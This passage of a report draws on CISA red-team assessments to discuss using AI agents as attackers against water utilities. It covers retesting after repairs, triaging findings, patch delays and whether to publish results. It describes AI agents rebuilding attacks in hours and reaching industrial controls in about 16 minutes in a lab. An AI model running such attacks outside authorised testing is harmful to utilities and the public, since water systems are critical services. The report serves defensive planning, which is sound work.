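CISA also compared how well the two organisations detected each stage of the attack. The government organisation's software raised low- and medium-severity alerts too, but they were lost among thousands of false ones, some with higher ratings. Staff reviewed one set of alerts that the testers had caused, but marked them as false because they couldn't work out who owned the system or what it did. The utility's staff acted on alerts of similar severity, which suggests that buying a more sensitive detector wouldn't have helped the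 government organisation much. It needed a record of who owned each system, fewer false alerts, and written rules on who could disconnect a computer.

WaterISAC concludes that the utility did well because its staff knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, not because of a bigger budget. That is encouraging for small utilities and probably right, but a comparison of two organisations can't prove it, since they will have differed in many other ways. Paganini attributes the difference entirely to detection and response, which is too strong for the same reason.

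The weaknesses CISA found at the two organisations were also ordinary. eWeek notes that they were bad settings, exposed passwords and excessive permissions, not previously unknown software flaws. Readers at other utilities can start checking for the same weaknesses themselves the same day. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that CISA stressed effective processes and communication, which small teams can also achieve.

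Such a report should also list the defenses that worked. The computer in the utility's buffer network had no outgoing internet connection, so the testers' software couldn't run on it. Unless the report mentions this, someone may later add a connection for convenience.

A good report doesn't always lead to repairs. In an earlier assessment of an infrastructure operator, CISA found that leaders had given low priority to a weakness their security team had identified, because they misjudged how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do. CISA also reported that the testers got into the organisation through something left over from an earlier programme for finding vulnerabilities. Repairs should therefore start with removing whatever the exercise left behind. This takes longer after an attack by an AI agent, because nobody planned its steps and someone has to search the full record for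 accounts and files it created.

It also helps if the testers stay after the exercise to discuss their findings. In a type of assessment that CISA described in 2024, the red team simulates a long, unannounced intrusion and then works directly with the organisation on what the team found. An agent can't fully replace the testers in these discussions, so an owner who uses one should keep somebody available who understands the run and can answer the engineers' questions.

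### Repeating the attack after a repair

The clearest advantage of an AI adversary is that it can return the night after a repair to test it, whereas a human red team may not be available again for a year. The water treatment study suggests that an agent may need only hours to rebuild a complex attack.

The owner needs to retest in two ways, by replaying the saved attack to check whether the repair closes the original route and by letting the agent attack freely to see whether there is another. If the utility deletes a readable password that the agent used, the replay will fail, but a free-running agent might find a second copy on another server. An owner who ran only the replay would miss that copy and report the problem as solved.

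A replay of the agent's attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as someone renaming a server that week, so the referees should check that it stopped at the repaired step. An engineer should then check that the plant still works, because a firewall rule that keeps out the agent might also block a low-water alarm.

A complete repair is easier to confirm than a partial one. Suppose the agent got through in six of ten runs before the repair and in none of ten afterwards. If the repair had no effect, all six successes would fall in the first ten runs by chance only about 0.5% of the time. With three successes before and none after, that chance is about 11%, so the owner should do more runs before closing the finding.

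An agent may also change what counts as a good enough repair. Isolating a computer within 20 minutes was fast enough against CISA's testers, but in Booz Allen's laboratory, AI models got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The comparison is rough because the test took place in a laboratory, not at this utility, but it is a good reason to let software isolate an office computer immediately and have a person review the decision afterwards. The same rule would be dangerous in the control room, where cutting off a computer could leave the operators unable to see the tank levels.

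### More findings than the staff can check

AI produces findings cheaply, but people still have to check them. The British government teams that searched their own code spent £13,000 on models for 407 findings, or about £32 each. If an engineer costs £40 an hour and needs two hours to check a finding, each check costs £80. One person would need 20 weeks to check 400 of them, without repairing anything. A small utility with one IT worker would struggle with its findings as the government organisation did with its alerts, and could lose track of the important ones in the same way.

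Many findings may also be wrong. At the error rate of the cheaper ARTEMIS version in the university study, about 45 of every 100 findings would be false, even though that version checked its findings before submitting them. An AI reviewer therefore can't be relied on to solve the problem. False findings are especially disruptive in a plant, where acting on one may mean stopping a pump unnecessarily.

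Staff can first shorten the list by merging duplicates, since ten runs may report the same weakness ten times, and by removing any weaknesses that exist only in the simulation. For the rest, the owner can require evidence that a second person can reproduce on a copy or a spare unit. Findings that nobody understands should stay open until someone identifies the system's owner, because the government organisation dismissed a real intrusion at that point.

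The number of findings is a poor guide to what to fix first. Suppose an agent reaches the plant in 12 runs, nine times through a contractor's account and three times through an old server. Fixing the account comes first, even if the server has 30 flaws. For software updates, CISA refers organisations to its directive on setting priorities by risk. The directive can't account for details that only the plant's engineers know, such as which controller runs the town's only pump.

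### Why repair takes longer in a plant

An office computer can usually restart overnight to install an update, but a pump controller may have to wait for a planned outage and for the supplier to confirm that the update works with its equipment. Sabin notes that upgrading can disrupt services.

These delays add up. If a plant shuts down for maintenance every six months and its supplier takes four months to approve an update, a repair takes between four and ten months from when the flaw is found, and seven on average, even if everyone works on schedule. Using an agent to find the flaw in one night doesn't shorten the repair time.

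Some equipment never gets an update because its manufacturer has stopped supporting it. Replacing a controller may mean rewriting its program, testing it and training the operators, so the utility may keep the old one for years. When patching isn't immediately feasible, CISA advises organisations to consider removing the equipment or adding compensating controls, which are measures that make the weakness harder to exploit. At a waterworks, removal might mean disconnecting the controller from the network and sending someone to adjust it by hand.

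The table shows how this works for two of the utility's weaknesses and for two invented ones at a plant.

| Weakness | What to do now | Lasting repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable password on an office system | Change the password | Stop storing passwords this way, and cut the account's permissions | Replay the attack, then let the agent search freely |
| Software accounts that can log in without restrictions | Cancel access that attackers may have copied | Restrict log-ins by location or risk | Repeat the attempt from outside the permitted locations |
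| Controller with an available update | Let only one engineering computer connect to it | Install the update at the next outage | Try the update on a spare, then attack the barrier |
| Controller without manufacturer support | Let only one engineering computer connect to it | Replace the controller | Attack the barrier and leave the controller alone |

A barrier around an old controller is also convenient to test, because the agent can work from the office side without sending anything to the controller. But barriers weaken over time, for example when someone adds an exception for a contractor's temporary connection and nobody removes it. The owner should rerun the test after every such change, which is realistic because agents are cheap to run.

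### Who sees the findings

According to GRC Report's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose a Divide in How Security Teams Respond*, CISA gave each of the two organisations its own findings and recommendations, then worked with both on a public advisory that named neither. An owner who commissions an exercise privately can also keep the findings private and publish the lessons, except where the law requires a report.

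The main argument for sharing findings is that other organisations probably have the same problems. Neither of CISA's two organisations restricted how its software accounts logged in, and neither had a process for cancelling stolen access. Within two days, WaterISAC turned the advisory into a few paragraphs of advice for small utilities, which it couldn't have done with a confidential report. Starks reported that CISA published its first such advisory in 2023 and few since. There is even less public evidence on AI adversaries, and much of it comes from companies with something to sell. Ordinary infrastructure owners would improve it considerably by publishing their results, including the failed attacks.

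The argument for keeping a finding secret is strongest while the weakness remains. If a repair takes ten months, a published finding helps criminals until it is done, and an unsupported controller may stay exposed until it is replaced. Removing the utility's name only partly protects it, since a region may have only one utility of a given size. CISA's assessments are also voluntary, so organisations that expect publication to embarrass them may stop asking for them.

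AI agents strengthen the arguments both for and against publishing findings. Owners could once publish a general description of an attack on the assumption that specialists would need weeks to rebuild it. If an agent can rebuild it in hours, the description becomes more useful both to other utilities testing themselves and to criminals. The saved record of a successful run is even more sensitive, because it may work as an attack without any rebuilding.

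A reasonable compromise is to publish the causes, the detection times and whether the repair worked, but withhold the sequence of attack steps and the model of the equipment. If the flaw is in a supplier's product, the supplier should hear first, since nobody else can issue an update. The supplier can then give the details privately to other owners of the same equipment. Waiting for the supplier will sometimes leave those owners exposed for months without knowing it, so the supplier needs a deadline for telling them.

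### Help for small utilities

After attacks on water systems in several states in summer 2026, CISA and the US Environmental Protection Agency urged utilities to take protective action immediately. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) responded by stressing vigilance. Appeals like these do little to help a utility that has no staff free to act on them.

Several programmes are meant to fill that gap. Sabin reported in October that the White House, leading AI companies and security organisations had launched initiatives within weeks of each other to lower costs and provide resources for infrastructure operators. The White House effort followed the attacks on water systems, and Anthropic has a programme for critical infrastructure. The consulting firm Accenture launched a foundation with Dragos and SANS to strengthen the cyber defences of American utilities. All three sell services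 in this field, so a utility should check whether the free help leads to a paid contract.

Government help is shrinking in places. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reported that CISA would roll back services that support critical infrastructure. New programmes from foundations and companies may replace some of these services, but a foundation can choose which utilities it helps, and a company can end its offer when its priorities change.

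Whether the programmes work would be better measured by how many known weaknesses each utility had closed after a year, and how many stayed closed when somebody attacked again. The number of utilities that sign up will be a poor measure. A programme that pays only for finding weaknesses could even make things worse for a utility with one IT worker, who would get a longer list of problems and no extra time to fix them. Before accepting an offer, the utility should ask whether it also pays for an engineer to install updates and for replacing controllers that can't be updated.
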